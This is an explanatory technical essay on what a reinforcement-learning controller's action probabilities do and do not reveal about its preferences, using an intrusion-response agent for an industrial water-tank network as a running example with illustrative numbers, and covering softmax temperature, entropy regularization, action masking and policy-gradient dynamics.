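# What a Learned Controller's Action Probabilities Reveal About Its Preferences

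## What a learned controller outputs and what its probabilities could mean

A learned controller is a program that operates another system, such as a robot, a game character or a computer network, using a rule learned in training rather than written by an engineer. Many of these controllers choose from a short, fixed list of actions. At each step, a neural network takes in a description of the situation and assigns each action a probability. This mapping from situations to probabilities is the controller's policy, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in situation s.

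These probabilities look like a ranking. If waiting gets 56% and restarting a machine gets 34%, a reader might infer that the controller rates waiting as the better move, perhaps by a wide margin, and that there is some reason for this. Anyone who has to approve, repair or supervise a controller would like to know how much of that is true.

Most controllers of this kind are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its policy to make actions that lead to high scores more probable.

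### An agent that guards two water tanks

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, KTH Royal Institute of Technology, September 2026) describes a controller that defends a small industrial network against intruders. OT, or operational technology, refers to the computers that run physical processes. The network has three supervisory computers ("hosts"), two industrial control units and two water tanks. The intruder starts inside the office network, scans the hosts, breaks into one, studies how it commands the tanks, and then tampers with them.

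The agent cannot see any of this directly. Every 30 seconds it receives six packet counts: one for traffic between the parts of the network, three for traffic between each host and the office side, and two for traffic to the control units. It then takes one of seven actions. It can do nothing, reset one of the three hosts, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its address and credentials, which removes the intruder but can interrupt the plant.

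Le and Stadler built a replica of the network in software containers, collected 40,000 half-minute periods of traffic over 14 days, and used them to make a fast simulator. Training in the simulator took about an hour. They then tested the agents on the replica against three styles of attacker, with 20 runs of 100 steps for each.

The best agent maintains 500 guesses about the true condition of the network and updates them every period. It gives its policy a summary of these guesses, such as the share in which the intruder has broken into a given host, instead of the raw packet counts. This agent performed almost as well as a comparison agent that had a full view of the network. Agents that used the raw counts did worse, and they tended to do worse with four periods of counts than with one.

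Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that updating the 500 guesses requires a model of how the attacker behaves, so the best agent relies on a description of its adversary. Le and Stadler did not study other networks or types of attack, and they left operational safety to future work. They report total cost, not action probabilities, so every logit, action probability and action value given for this agent below is invented for illustration.

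### State, reward and the value of an action

The state is the full condition of the system at one moment: how far the intruder has got on each host, whether each tank is working normally, and what the intruder did last. Le and Stadler's model has 7,500 possible states. The agent never observes the state itself, so the s in π(a|s) here stands for whatever the network takes as input.

For the best KTH agent, that input already consists of probabilities, which are easy to confuse with the action probabilities it outputs. A 60% chance that an intruder controls a host is an estimate about the world, so it differs from a 60% chance that the agent will reset that host. An operator's screen could show either. Pogorelec notes that one could build a console for the estimate without any reinforcement learning.

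Reward is the score for a single step. Le and Stadler use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Each step costs 0.2 for a host the intruder has scanned, 1.5 for one it has broken into, and 3.5 for one it has inspected well enough to command the tanks. A corrupted tank costs 10 per step. Resets cost 2 per host and 3 per tank process, so resetting everything costs 12.

The return is the total reward from a given moment onward, usually with later rewards discounted. During training, Le and Stadler discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. The action value, written Q, is the expected return from taking a particular action now and following a specified policy afterwards.

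Suppose an intruder has fully inspected a host with probability p. Resetting the host has a cost of 2 now, while leaving it alone adds a cost of 3.5 at the next step if the intruder is there. Counting only these costs, resetting is better when 3.5p is greater than 2, so when p is above about 0.57. The hand-written rule that Le and Stadler used as a baseline works similarly: it weights each stage of intrusion by its probability and cost, and resets the worst host once the sum passes a threshold. A proper action value includes other costs, such as the 10 per step for a corrupted tank and the cost of everything the agent does later. It also depends on the policy that follows, because doing nothing now is less dangerous if the agent will respond well a minute from now.

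The advantage of an action is its value minus the average value of all actions in that state, weighted by their probabilities under the policy. An action with a positive advantage does better than the policy's usual behavior there. The KTH agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that raises the probability of actions with positive estimated advantage and lowers that of the others, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. Training included a small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, which can also affect their final values.

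### From scores to probabilities

The network does not produce probabilities directly. Its last layer gives each action a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a chapter of an introductory course, compares such a policy to a classifier whose categories are the actions. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a / α) / Σ_b exp(z_b / α)

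Here z_a is the logit of action a, the sum is over all actions, and α is the temperature, which is 1 by default.

To keep the sums short, this example uses four of the KTH agent's seven actions and assigns them the logits 2, 1.5, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 4.48, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 13.24. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the probability of that action. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every logit.

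| Action | Logit | Probability | Probability at half the temperature | Action value | Advantage at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 0.56 | 0.72 | −20 | −0.2 |
| Reset host 1 | 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.26 | −18 | +1.8 |
| Reset tank 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 | −23 | −3.2 |
| Reset everything | −1 | 0.03 | 0.002 | −30 | −10.2 |

The lower temperature keeps the actions in the same order but changes the ratios between their probabilities. With the same network, doing nothing goes from 1.6 to 2.7 times as probable as resetting the host. In general, the ratio between the probabilities of actions a and b is exp((z_a − z_b) / α), so at a given temperature only the differences between logits matter. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

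The probabilities alone therefore do not determine the logits, because widely spaced logits at a high temperature can give the same probabilities as closely spaced logits at a low temperature.

The policy's entropy, −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), measures how evenly it spreads probability across actions. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions, when all are equally likely. For the four actions in the table, the maximum is 1.39. The policy's entropy is 0.99 at the original temperature and 0.66 at half that temperature.

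### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who looks at the table and remarks that the agent "prefers" doing nothing to resetting the host might mean any of these:

1. In this situation the agent would do nothing about 56 times in 100 and reset the host about 34 times.
2. Doing nothing is the better action for the agent's objective.
3. The distance between 0.56 and 0.34 shows how much better it is.
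4. The numbers reveal why the agent leans that way.

The claim about frequency is true by construction if the agent draws its actions at random from these probabilities and nothing alters them beforehand. The other claims need evidence beyond the probabilities themselves.

The claim about order fails in the table. Resetting the host has the higher action value, −18 against −20, and is the only action with a positive advantage, yet it is only the second most probable action. The definitions allow this. Further training with accurate estimates would tend to move probability toward the reset, but engineers stop training at some point, and advantage estimates are noisy. A well-trained controller may get the order right nearly everywhere, but this has to be checked for each controller.

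The field's vocabulary makes the claim about gaps look safer than it is. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the standard textbook, uses "preferences" for the scores that go into the softmax. The larger an action's preference, the more often the program takes the action, but the book says that the preference "has no interpretation in terms of reward."

Their simplest learning rule shows why. After each action, the program compares the reward with a running average. If the reward was above average, the action's score goes up and the other scores go down; if it was below, the opposite happens. Each score is the sum of many small corrections and never estimates how much reward the action brings. In a later chapter, Sutton and Barto add that when one action is best, its score can grow without limit relative to the others, if the network allows it, even though the real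 difference in return is finite. A large gap between scores may therefore reflect long training as much as a large difference in value.

It is less confusing to call the scores logits, and to keep "preference" for an ordering of the actions by how well they serve the objective. "Ranking" can then mean only the order of the probabilities.

An earlier tool from the same KTH group, presented in *A System for Interactive Examination of Learned Security Policies* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022), helps explain why a learned defender acts. It is a web page that steps through an attack as a debugger steps through a program, and plots the probability that the defender will act at each moment. When the attacker ran a port scan, the traffic measurements jumped and a defensive action became highly probable. When the attacker used a quieter ping scan, the measurements did not change and the defender missed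 it. When the attacker stayed passive for a long time, the defender sometimes acted against ordinary client traffic as if it were an attack.

In that last case, the plot could accurately show what the defender was going to do even though the action was a mistake. A user can learn that the defender responds to jumps in traffic if they compare the port scan with the ping scan and look at the measurements beside the probabilities. The probability at a single moment would not show this.

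### What to record before reading the numbers

Even the modest claim about frequency depends on how the controller chooses an action after the softmax. It can sample, drawing an action at random according to the probabilities, or it can always take the most probable action. Under the second rule, the agent in the table always does nothing in this situation and never resets the host, even though resetting has a probability of 0.34.

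Whether a controller samples from its probabilities or always takes its most probable action can greatly affect its score. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained controllers with PPO on eight video games and ran the same networks on the same unfamiliar levels under both rules. In a mining game, the networks averaged 5.93 when they sampled and 0.60 when they took the top action, while random play scored 1.17. So networks that had clearly learned something did worse than chance when they always took the top action. In another game, fruitbot, taking the top action did better than sampling, 25.79 against 22.89, so no single correction can convert one kind of score into the other. The two rules nearly coincide when a policy is sharply peaked, but Keshari's training runs were short and left most of the policies with widely spread probabilities.

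People may also use different rules to choose actions from the probabilities, so two people with the same file of weights can easily end up running different controllers. Keshari examined twelve published codebases for these games, eleven of which test on unfamiliar levels. All eleven sample the actions of policies like these, but nine don't explicitly set that rule where the code runs the test. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, the advice page of a widely used software library, recommends trying the top action instead, because this "frequently leads to better performance."

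Safety figures can have the same problem. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) compares one set of weights under both rules and finds perfect scores on the worst outcomes when the controller takes the top action. The advantage disappears under sampling, and the paper attributes the perfect scores largely to the mode of evaluation.

Knowing whether several actions on the list do the same thing also helps in interpreting the probabilities. Keshari's games offer 15 actions, of which only 4 to 11 have distinct effects, and between 32% and 66% of the measured entropy came from probability spread over equivalent actions. Suppose three buttons all move a character left and have probability 0.2 each, while the one button for moving right has 0.4. The top action is "right", although the policy goes left 60% of the time. Adding up the equivalents changed the leading behavior on 38% of steps in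 the mining game. This describes the policy better, but acting on the corrected choice did not raise the scores. The KTH list also has some overlap. While the intruder has discovered none of the hosts, resetting any one of them carries a penalty of 2 and leaves it undiscovered.

A mask is code that rules out certain actions in certain states by replacing their logits with a huge negative number before the softmax. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give a simple example: four actions with probability 0.25 each become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33 when a mask removes the third. Suppose a rule at the water plant forbids resetting host 1 during a delicate operation. The probabilities in the table become 0.84, 0, 0.11 and 0.04. The zero comes from the plant's rule, and the network's logit for that reset is still 1.5. Sometimes the rule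 reflects human judgment rather than physical limits. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025), for example, uses masks to build human expertise into a controller.

Reading the logits from before the mask is a poor way around this if the mask was also there during training. Huang and Ontañón show that a masked logit then receives no correction from the outcome. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training lowers the logit of a permitted action that turns out badly, but not that of a forbidden one. The raw logits could therefore rank a forbidden action above a permitted one that is merely poor. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, in a small strategy game about harvesting resources, the average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the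 smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest.

A filter can also act after the controller has chosen an action. A shield, for instance, blocks or replaces an action that would break a stated safety rule, so a log of executed actions may not match the network's output. Anyone interpreting a controller should use the running code to record the temperature, the action rule, and every mask or filter between the network and the machine. Keshari warns that a test program can be labeled deterministic but still sample at every step.

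In the KTH study, Le and Stadler do not state whether their agents sampled actions from the policy's probabilities or always took the most probable action during the tests. Their formal model defines a defender's strategy as a function that returns one action, but PPO trains a policy that returns probabilities. The answer should be in their released code. Without that answer, a probability of 0.34 for resetting a host could mean that the agent resets it about one time in three when the policy gives that probability, or that it never does.

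## Controllers trained with an entropy term

The case for reading action probabilities as preferences is strongest for controllers trained with an entropy term. This training rewards a controller for a high return and also for keeping its probabilities spread out, with a coefficient α that sets the weight of the entropy. If such training ran to completion, anyone who knew α could calculate the differences in value between actions from their probabilities.

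Engineers usually add an entropy term to improve training, not to help interpret the policy. A policy that becomes nearly deterministic too early stops trying alternatives, so training may miss a better one. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) found in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* that in some environments a more random policy also makes the training objective smoother, which allows larger learning steps.

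### The policy that maximizes return plus entropy

Start with a single decision in which each action a has a known value Q(a). The policy should maximize its average value plus α times its entropy:

Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) ln π(a)

Define V = α ln Σ exp(Q(a)/α) and π*(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/α). This definition of V makes the probabilities π*(a) add up to one. It also means that Q(a) = V + α ln π*(a), and substituting this into the objective gives

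V − α Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π*(a))

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy and V is the highest score any policy can reach. The best policy is therefore a softmax with values in place of logits and α as the temperature.

In a sequence of decisions the same argument applies at every state, but the values have to include the entropy the controller will collect later. The "soft" action value is the reward now plus the discounted V of the next state, where V already contains the future entropy bonuses. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive the optimal policy in this form:

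π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

Taking logarithms and subtracting one action from another removes V:

ln π(a|s) − ln π(b|s) = (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))/α

So actions with higher probabilities have higher soft values, and multiplying a gap in log-probability by α gives the gap in soft value. The invented defender in the previous section gave doing nothing a probability of 0.56 and resetting a host a probability of 0.34, which differ by 0.5 in log-probability. If this policy were optimal for α = 1, doing nothing would be better by 0.5 cost units. For α = 0.01, the same probabilities would mean a difference of 0.005.

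Because V cancels, the probabilities give only the differences in value between actions in the same state. A controller facing four disastrous options can have the same probabilities as one facing four excellent options.

Nachum and colleagues also proved a converse, which in principle allows a check. If a policy and a table of state values satisfy V(s) − γV(s′) = r − α ln π(a|s) for every state and action, then both are optimal for return plus entropy. Here r is the reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state. (If the next state is random, the average of V(s′) replaces V(s′).) The condition covers every action, including those the controller almost never takes, so a log of its ordinary behavior is not enough to verify it.

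The formula also connects the two main families of training methods. Policy gradient methods, such as PPO, adjust action probabilities directly, while Q-learning estimates action values and derives behavior from them. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) writes the action values as V + α ln π, up to a constant, and proves that the average Q-learning update then equals a policy gradient update plus a term that fits V. In this setting, a network trained to estimate action values also defines a policy, and vice versa.

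This doesn't guarantee that either kind of network has accurate values. Schulman and colleagues note that Q-learning's value estimates are very inaccurate in practice, even when the resulting behavior is good. At α = 0.01, the exact match also requires a weight of 100 on fitting V, where 0.5 is normal, and they found that such a high weight made learning unstable.

### Training that starts from a reference policy

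Instead of rewarding entropy, engineers can penalize the controller for moving away from a reference policy π₀, such as one copied from human operators. Schulman and colleagues use this more general version, with α times the KL divergence from π₀ as the penalty. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by the same exponential as before, so that

ln(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = ln(π₀(a|s)/π₀(b|s)) + (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))/α

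Suppose operators at the water plant do nothing 90% of the time in some situation and reset the host 5% of the time. A defender trained from that reference policy with α = 1 gives the two actions equal probability. The reset must then have a soft value ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 higher than doing nothing, to offset its lower reference probability, even though the equal probabilities look like indifference. Without knowing the reference policy, a reader can't tell how much of an action's probability comes from training and how much the controller inherited.

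If the reference gives every action the same probability, the penalty differs from an ordinary entropy bonus only by a constant, α ln n per step for n actions. This constant is harmless if every episode has the same length. But a positive constant at every step favors longer episodes, and Schulman and colleagues found that it made a big difference to performance in Atari games, where a player can die early. An action that ends the episode can therefore look worse under an entropy bonus than under the corresponding penalty.

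### A bonus for the current state only

Many policy gradient programs use a simpler method that pushes the policy toward higher entropy in the states it visits but leaves entropy out of the return, so an action gets no credit for leading to states where the controller can be random later. Schulman and colleagues call this the "naive" version and call the version that includes entropy in the return "proper". With a coefficient of 0.01 on Atari games, the proper version performed as well as the naive one, or possibly better.

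The naive version is harder to analyze because its updates do not follow the gradient of a single overall objective. *Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that the naive version maximizes a lower bound on return plus long-term entropy, provided that successive policies stay close. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues, 2016) derives a simple form for the naive version's stationary point, where the average update is zero.

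Suppose every action in every state has its own logit. The return pushes the logit of action a by an amount proportional to π(a|s) A(s,a), where A is the advantage. The entropy bonus pushes it by −α π(a|s) (ln π(a|s) + H(s)), where H is the policy's entropy in that state. Training comes to rest when the two cancel:

A(s,a) = α (ln π(a|s) + H(s))

Subtracting the equation for action b gives the same relation as before, except that Q is now the ordinary action value, with no future entropy in it:

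ln π(a|s) − ln π(b|s) = (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))/α

The cruder method's result is easier to interpret because, at its stationary point, the most probable action is the one with the highest expected return, given how the policy itself behaves afterward. PPO's limit on the size of each update doesn't move this point, because the policy is no longer changing there.

The defender in the previous section's table can't be at such a point. It was more likely to do nothing even though doing nothing had a value 2 lower, and no positive entropy coefficient would make the lower-valued action more probable.

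Even at a stationary point, the probabilities can make a small difference in value look large. Schulman and colleagues describe 0.01 as the usual coefficient. With that coefficient, if two actions differ in value by 0.1, their log-probabilities differ by 0.1/0.01 = 10, and the better action gets a probability of 0.99995. In Le and Stadler's units, 0.1 is half the penalty for leaving one scanned host alone for one 30-second step. The same difference would give 0.73 with a coefficient of 0.1 and 0.52 with a coefficient of 1. Near-certainty may therefore reflect a trivial difference in value or an enormous one.

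### Why trained networks depart from the formula

**Rescaled advantages.** Many PPO programs divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation σ. The stationary point then has A/σ in place of A, so the log-probability gap between two actions is their value gap divided by ασ. With α = 0.01, σ = 5 and a value gap of 0.1, the better of two actions has a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.99995. Rescaling changes the size of the log-probability gaps but not the order of the actions. Because σ varies from batch to batch and is not part of the finished network, someone who knows only α can't convert probabilities into values.

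A neural network computes the logits for every state from the same weights, so changing a weight to correct one state also alters the logits in many others. O'Donoghue and colleagues say that the formula is therefore unlikely to hold exactly, though it may hold approximately if the network is flexible enough. They show that the stationary point amounts to fitting the log-probabilities to the action values as well as the network allows. The fit weights each error by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action. Rare actions in rare states often matter for safety, but they count for very little in the fit, so their probabilities are the least reliable guide to value.

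Suppose two actions differ in value by 2, the penalty for one host reset in the KTH study. With an entropy coefficient of 0.01, the log-probability gap at the stationary point is 200, which gives the worse action a probability of about 1 in 10⁸⁷. No training run reaches that point, because each correction to a logit is proportional to the action's probability. The corrections shrink as the action becomes rare, and soon the controller stops trying it at all.

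Rescaling preserves the order of the actions. Early stopping often does too, at least where the differences in value are large and the controller has had plenty of experience. In either case, there is little reason to trust the sizes of the gaps between actions.

### How future entropy can reverse the order

When the return includes an entropy term, even a perfectly trained controller can rank a worse action above a better one, because an action's soft value includes a bonus for the randomness it permits later.

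In an invented example without discounting, action A leads to a state with ten options, one worth +1 and nine worth −20. Action B leads to a state with ten options, each worth −1. A competent controller should take A and then the +1 option, for a return of 1, because B always gives −1.

After A, the controller has to choose the one good option almost every time, so its entropy is close to zero. The soft value of A is α ln(exp(1/α) + 9 exp(−20/α)), which is 1.00 at α = 1. After B, the choice makes no difference, so the controller can choose uniformly and get the maximum entropy, ln 10 = 2.30. The soft value of B is therefore −1 + 2.30 = 1.30. The optimal policy for return plus entropy chooses B with probability 0.575 and A with probability 0.425, which gives an average return of about −0.15.

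| α | Soft value of A | Soft value of B | Probability of A, entropy in the return | Probability of A, bonus for current state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | −0.54 | 0.9995 | 0.99995 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.425 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 3.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |

A ranks first again once α falls below 2/ln 10, or about 0.87. With 100 useless options after B instead of ten, α would have to be below 0.43. The ten options could be ten buttons that do the same thing, like the duplicate actions in Keshari's video games, so adding redundant buttons to a controller's action list can change which of two earlier actions it ranks higher.

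The last column shows the stationary point when the bonus covers only the current state. Here the ranking is correct for every α in the table. It reverses when α exceeds about 4.7, but for a different reason. The policy is then so random that after A it picks a −20 option nearly one time in ten, which makes A the worse choice under that policy. If an operator switched this controller to always taking its top action, it would still choose B, even though the randomness that made A worse would be gone.

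*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a similar problem with continuous actions, where the controller picks any number between −1 and 1. At the start, negative numbers lead to a good state and the rest to a bad one. In the good state, numbers within 0.1 of zero earn +1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. With α = 1 and a discount of 0.99, the soft value of going to the good state is −0.603, against −0.304 for the bad state.

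Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm that includes entropy in the return, settled on the bad half. A separate network trained on the same experience, but without entropy in the return, gave higher values to the good half. PPO, run without an entropy bonus, also settled on the good half.

Continuous actions make the problem worse because their entropy can be negative. A controller that chooses uniformly from a range of width 0.2 has an entropy of ln 0.2 = −1.61, so the entropy term penalizes it for being precise. Entropy over a discrete list of actions is never negative, so there precision only reduces the controller's bonus.

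Zhang and colleagues then proved a general result, which they call entropy bifurcation. Adding states to any decision problem with continuous actions can make the optimal policy for return plus entropy follow any chosen distribution over actions, however bad, in any one of the original states. This can be done without changing that policy's behavior in the other original states or the policy that is best for return alone.

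The construction inserts an extra state before each possible next state. In the extra state, one range of actions leads to the original destination and another leads to a new dead end. Adjusting the widths of these ranges and the reward at the dead end can give the extra state any soft value, and the soft values determine the policy. Doing this throughout the original problem produces a new one in which the policy that is optimal with the entropy term has the same return as the worst policy in the original.

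This example proves that reversed rankings can occur, but its environment is deliberately hostile, so it doesn't estimate how often real tasks have this structure. A reversed ranking need not be a sign of insufficient training, since here optimizing the training objective produces it.

### Evidence from control tasks

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the problem also arises in fairly realistic tasks. They compared SAC, mostly with α = 0.2, against PPO in simulation, over five training runs for each task. SAC did worse at steering a fast wheeled vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot with eight joints. SAC learned quickly when the quadrotor's dynamics were simplified, but it always failed with realistic dynamics and four independent rotors, while PPO succeeded.

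At one moment when the vehicle was about to leave its path, the soft values favored steering further off course, because many different actions were about equally good or bad once the vehicle had strayed. The plain values, trained on the same data, had a small peak at braking and steering back, which is what PPO did. Similarly, SAC gave the quadrotor too little upward thrust at a point where the plain values favored more.

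SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so the comparison alone can't show that entropy caused the failures. Better evidence comes from a modified version of SAC that used the plain values to update the policy wherever they differed greatly from the soft ones. This mostly corrected the vehicle's and quadrotor's behavior. Zhang and colleagues don't propose it as a practical algorithm, since comparing the two sets of values across all actions is unrealistic in large problems. Automatically adjusting α improved SAC's performance on some of the difficult tasks, but SAC still didn't surpass PPO on them.

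Entropy helped on other tasks. SAC outperformed PPO at making a one-legged robot hop, balancing a two-link arm and getting around a wall to reach a goal. In the wall task, PPO got stuck in front of the wall because moving straight toward the goal brought an immediate reward. In the hopping task, SAC made the robot lean forward when a more stable pose had a higher plain value, and this risky move eventually led to higher rewards. So entropy is useful when a controller needs to escape mediocre behavior, but harmful when it needs a few precise actions to avoid a failure it can't recover from. In both cases, the controller gives a higher probability to an action with a lower plain value.

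### How large a reversal can be

When a controller chooses from a finite list of actions, future entropy can distort their ranking only by a limited amount. Entropy over n actions is at most ln n, so the bonus from all later steps is at most γα ln n/(1 − γ). A policy that is exactly optimal for return plus entropy can rank a worse action above a better one only if their true values, assuming the best play afterward, differ by less than this bound.

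For seven actions and a discount factor of 0.99, as in the KTH study, the limit is about 1.9 cost units at α = 0.01, slightly less than the cost of resetting one host. At α = 0.2 it is about 39, more than the cost of resetting the whole system three times. A reader who knows α can therefore judge whether a reversal could matter.

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) analyzes how much total return such a policy loses. This loss is known to be at most proportional to α. Müller and Cayci prove that in any given problem it eventually shrinks much faster as α decreases, roughly as exp(−Δ/α), where Δ is a constant that depends on the problem. In the example with actions A and B, the average loss is 1.15 at α = 1, 0.31 at α = 0.5 and 0.0009 at α = 0.2. At a small enough α, the remaining reversals reduce the return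 very little. But Δ is generally unknown for a real system, and what counts as a small α depends on the scale of the rewards.

*Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025) traces most of the poor performance of the discrete-action version of SAC on Atari games to entropy in the critic, the network that estimates action values. Removing entropy from the critic, while keeping the entropy bonus in the policy update, greatly improved scores across 20 games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, the modified algorithm averaged 0.92, compared with 0.68 for PPO. Leaving entropy in the critic also worked with a fixed α tuned for each game.

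The modification also makes the probabilities easier to interpret. Because the critic no longer includes entropy, the policy update pushes log-probability gaps toward plain value gaps divided by α, as at the stationary point of a policy gradient with a current-state bonus. However, the version that Asad and colleagues recommend adjusts α automatically during training to push the policy's average entropy toward a fixed target, so the same values can produce sharper or flatter probabilities depending on the target. Recovering value differences from the probabilities therefore requires the final α from the training log.

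## Controllers trained in other ways

Without an entropy term, the training objective doesn't tie the probabilities to the values. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) remark in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that if only return counts, one optimal policy gives all the probability in each state to a single best action. Under that policy, an action slightly worse than the best and an action that would wreck the plant both have probability zero, so the objective doesn't require the probabilities to rank one above the other.

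A softmax can't output an exact zero. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) points out that it reaches a deterministic policy only as the logits go to infinity. A real controller's rejected actions therefore keep small probabilities, and their order depends on how training went. The top of the ranking can also be arbitrary because, as *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (Liu, Li and Wei, 2024) notes, there may be more than one optimal policy. If two actions tie for best, a 99-to-1 split between them earns as much reward as an even one.

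### How past advantages add up

We can state exactly what a controller's action probabilities record if it was trained with the natural policy gradient. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) describes this algorithm as the prototype for PPO and similar methods.

Suppose the policy is a table with a separate logit for every action in every state. The ordinary gradient of the return with respect to one logit is

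d(s) π(a|s) A(s,a) / (1 − γ)

where d(s) is the discounted share of time the policy spends in state s. The same change in a logit can alter behavior a lot in one place and hardly at all in another, and the natural gradient corrects for this. It uses the logit changes x that satisfy

d(s) π(a|s) (x(s,a) − x̄(s)) = d(s) π(a|s) A(s,a) / (1 − γ)

where x̄(s) is the average of x under the policy. The factor d(s) π(a|s) cancels. Because advantages average to zero, x = A/(1 − γ) is a solution. With a step size of η, each update therefore adds w A(s,a) to the logit, where w = η/(1 − γ).

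This is the update that Agarwal and colleagues give. Applying it T times and subtracting the logit of action b from that of action a gives

ln(π_T(a|s)/π_T(b|s)) = ln(π₀(a|s)/π₀(b|s)) + w Σ (A_t(s,a) − A_t(s,b))

The sum runs over all T updates, and each term uses the advantages under the policy at that update. The log-ratio is therefore the controller's initial log-ratio plus the running total of past advantage gaps.

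Suppose the water-plant defender starts with equal probabilities for resetting a host and waiting, and w is 0.1. Early in training it rarely responds to an intruder later on, so resetting now is better by 1 for the first 50 updates. By then the defender has learned to respond a minute later, so waiting is better by 0.5 for the next 60 updates. The differences sum to 50 − 30 = 20, so the log-ratio is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the defender is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to reset the host as to wait. Every advantage was correct when the program used it, but the final probabilities rank the two actions in the wrong order. Another 40 updates would make the actions equally likely.

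If the gap had stayed at 1, the ratio would have grown from 2.7 after 10 updates to 148 after 50 and about 22,000 after 100.

An entropy bonus makes the effect of old gaps fade. With a bonus for the current state only, each natural gradient update also subtracts wα times the existing log-ratio, so the log-ratio mostly reflects about the last 1/(wα) updates. For α = 0.5, that is 20 updates, and the defender in the example ends up 2.4 times as likely to wait, which is the right order. For α = 0.01, the usual coefficient, that is 1,000 updates, and the defender is still 5.4 times as likely to reset. A controller trained with a small bonus may therefore be much closer to the running total than to the stationary point in the previous section.

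With exact values and enough updates, the natural gradient ranks actions correctly by value. Liu and colleagues prove that it converges to an optimal policy at any constant step size. As the policy settles, the advantage gaps settle too, and the later gaps eventually outweigh the early ones, so even rejected actions that differ in value end up in the right order. But this order comes from the algorithm; the objective does not require it, and engineers may stop training before it appears.

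### Plain gradients and rare actions

The plain policy gradient keeps the factor π(a|s), so it corrects rare actions slowly. For example, if three actions have probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the second has an advantage of −1 and the third −3, the logits of the second and third fall in proportion to 0.08 × 1 = 0.08 and 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. The third action's probability therefore rises relative to the second's, even though the third action is much worse.

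If this is the only state and the gradients are exact, the ratio between these two probabilities moves from 4 toward about 2.7, the inverse ratio of the two actions' shortfalls from the best action. Under the natural gradient, the ratio would grow without limit. Two controllers with the same objective and best action can therefore have very different gaps between the probabilities of their other actions.

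Sampling adds noise to the controller's action probabilities. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) gives the update after a single try. The chosen action's logit changes by η(1 − P)A and every other logit changes by −ηPA, where P is the probability of the action whose logit is changing. Suppose the controller tries an action with probability 0.5, it turns out well, and ηA is 1. Two untried actions with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1 then lose 0.4 and 0.1 from their logits, and the ratio between their probabilities falls from 4 to about 3, even though there is no new evidence about either action. These shifts average out over many samples, but whatever is left of them remains in the finished controller.

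Because a neural network uses the same weights for different actions, a training update can make an action less likely even when that action was counted as a success. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) studies language-model agents and proves that if all the sampled action sequences push the weights in similar directions and the unsuccessful ones dominate, every sampled sequence becomes less likely, including the successful ones.

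### Settling on the worse action

So far, the controller has kept trying enough actions for training to correct its mistakes. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows how a controller can stop trying enough of them. The paper's simplest test is a two-armed bandit, a problem with one state and two actions, called arms. The better arm always gives a reward of 1, and the worse arm always gives 0.

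Policy gradient programs usually subtract a number called the baseline from the reward before each update. The baseline doesn't change the average update, but it changes individual updates. Chung and colleagues used the natural gradient with a baseline of −1. The worse arm's reward of 0 then counts as +1, so pulling it makes the program more likely to pull it again. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs settled on the worse arm. Larger step sizes led to more failures, but the policies also became deterministic sooner.

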